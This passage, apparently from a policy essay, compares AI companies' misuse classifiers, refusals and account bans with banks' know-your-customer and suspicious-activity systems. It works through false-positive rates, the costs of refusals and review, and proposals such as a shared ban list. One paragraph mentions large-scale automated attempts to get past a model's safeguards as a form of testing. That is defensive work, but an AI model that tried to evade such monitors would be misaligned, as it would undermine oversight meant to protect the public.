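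An AI company can also refuse one request and leave the account open, whereas a bank that loses confidence in a customer often closes the account. A mistaken refusal usually takes only minutes of the user's time, so each wrongly flagged person is harmed less. But there may be more mistakes, because a company has less reason to be careful with refusals that seem harmless. This strengthens the prediction of excessive flagging.

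Repeated refusals can also lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, says that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests from biologists. A biologist who sends ten such requests a week has about a 10% chance of being flagged that week, while a laboratory that sends 1,000 should expect ten flags. Honest users who send many requests therefore face a higher risk of a ban than those who send few, even though each of their requests is no riskier.

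Review can also be cheap. At the community bank's average of 11 minutes per alert, checking all 10,089 flagged accounts in the example would take about 1,850 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A large AI company can afford that, so a profile score that flags mostly innocent users needn't lead to action against them. Language models could review the accounts for even less, but they may share the classifier's mistakes. The sanctions study concludes that humans should check the alerts a model dismisses, not the ones it escalates. The study's safety test had passed only because of a data error, which the researchers noticed when they compared the models with a simple rule.

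AI companies can also test their systems by committing offences themselves, whereas a bank can't easily launder money through its own accounts as a test. OpenAI used at least 200,000 hours of GPU time on automated attempts to get past Astra's safeguards, and it also tests its monitors on invented examples of misuse it hasn't yet seen. Such testing weakens the prediction about repeating old gaps, but only for attacks the testers can imagine. The tests also measure whether the system blocks a dangerous request, not whether it identifies a dangerous person.

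Two further differences put AI companies at a disadvantage. They have no equivalent of the SAR system for most kinds of misuse, though reports of child abuse material are an exception. A company that sees only its own users also can't learn that a customer it cleared has attacked someone through a competitor, which strengthens the prediction about gaps. Lacking a SAR system may matter less than it seems, because banks have one and still rarely learn whether their reports were right.

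The absence of shared records also protects innocent users, because someone wrongly banned by one company can go to another. If five companies each wrongly banned one honest user in 1,000, independently of the others, and a ban by one applied at all five, about five honest users in 1,000 would lose access to all of them. The number would probably be lower in practice, because the companies would wrongly ban some of the same users.

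Finally, a single miss may do enormous harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an honest user $20 in lost time, and an attack would cost $100 million. If refusing would always prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the request leads to one exceeds one in five million. On these figures, a precision far below 1% could be reasonable. This makes it more likely that companies will flag many innocent people, but also less clear that they would be wrong to do so.

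But refusing doesn't always prevent the attack. If the attacker can get equally good help from an open-weight model nine times out of ten, the threshold rises to one in 500,000. *BioSecBench-Refusal* also says a single exchange is unlikely to be enough to cause harm in biology. The argument from catastrophe is therefore strongest for the few capabilities that nobody else offers and for patterns that build up over many requests, and it is a poor reason to stop someone who wants to check her own website.

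### Proposals for bank-style checks

Several researchers have proposed copying banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would have cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk ones to the US government. It sensibly warns that covering every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports a similar use of KYC and calls it "a natural extension of its success in finance". Banks have succeeded in collecting identity documents, but nobody knows what share of launderers their risk ratings catch.

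*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for checking users of AI models. A research institution would vouch for each user of a biological design tool, and the company that runs the tool would screen its outputs and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's stated purpose. A flu-vaccine researcher who generated sequences resembling viral proteins would pass review, but a user who had said she was studying mitochondria would face more questions about similar sequences. Stated purpose is a good basis for a second check because it adds information that the sequence doesn't contain.

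The plan gives no error rates and leaves flagging thresholds as an open problem. Feldman and colleagues argue that systems with many false positives are a bad way to govern biology, and they would require a human to review any suspension. This is consistent with the banking record. Their claim that banks rely on objective exclusion criteria is true of sanctions lists, but not of customer ratings or decisions to file a SAR.

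They also propose a shared list of users who have lost access for misuse, so that offenders can't just move to another company. This would solve a real problem, but the plan leaves appeals to each company. The list would at least need a way to pass one company's corrections on to all the others.

### Designing a better score

A company that scores its users should use their profiles to decide how closely to look at them, and base any action on their behaviour. If the tester's profile is unusual, the company can ask for a client reference before she uses the most dangerous capabilities, but it has no good reason to ban her for it. OpenAI's system card describes a suitable range of responses, from extra monitoring, through an invitation to apply for vetted access, to a ban. But it also calls acting against whole accounts "a coarse tool" where the same skills serve attack and defence.

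The company should also act against the right person. Developers who build products on OpenAI's API can attach an anonymous identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the rest. OpenAI recommends this but doesn't require it. A company that expects to make thousands of mistakes also needs a way to undo them, but OpenAI currently can't unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is permanent for that identifier.

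Unlike a bank that has filed a SAR, an AI company can normally tell the user what happened. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed in June to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It has also introduced identity checks through which people with flagged accounts can appeal before a ban (SC Media, 2026, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*). Telling users helps attackers learn what triggers a refusal, so a company may have to withhold the exact rule. An identity check is also a weak appeal for the tester, because nobody doubted who she was.

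To measure how well its scoring works, the company would need to record the reason for each ban, so that a model meant to detect cyberattacks doesn't learn to detect foreign sign-ups instead. It would also need to investigate a random sample of accounts it hadn't flagged. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no serious misuse, so the sample should favor accounts that could do the most damage while giving every account some chance of selection.

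A high score is also weak evidence of what a company had reason to know. If one of the 90 correctly flagged users in the example later attacks a hospital, an investigator who finds the flag in the company's records may think the company ignored a warning. But 10,088 other accounts had the same flag, and all but 89 of them were innocent. When the flag appeared, the chance that this user was dangerous was about one in 112, which was a reason to look at the account but did not amount to knowledge of an attack.

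Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes a similar distinction for individual requests, stating that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The company's knowledge depends much more on what it did after the flag. If a reviewer read messages in which the user named the hospital and asked how to disable its backups, the company knew a great deal, regardless of the user's score.
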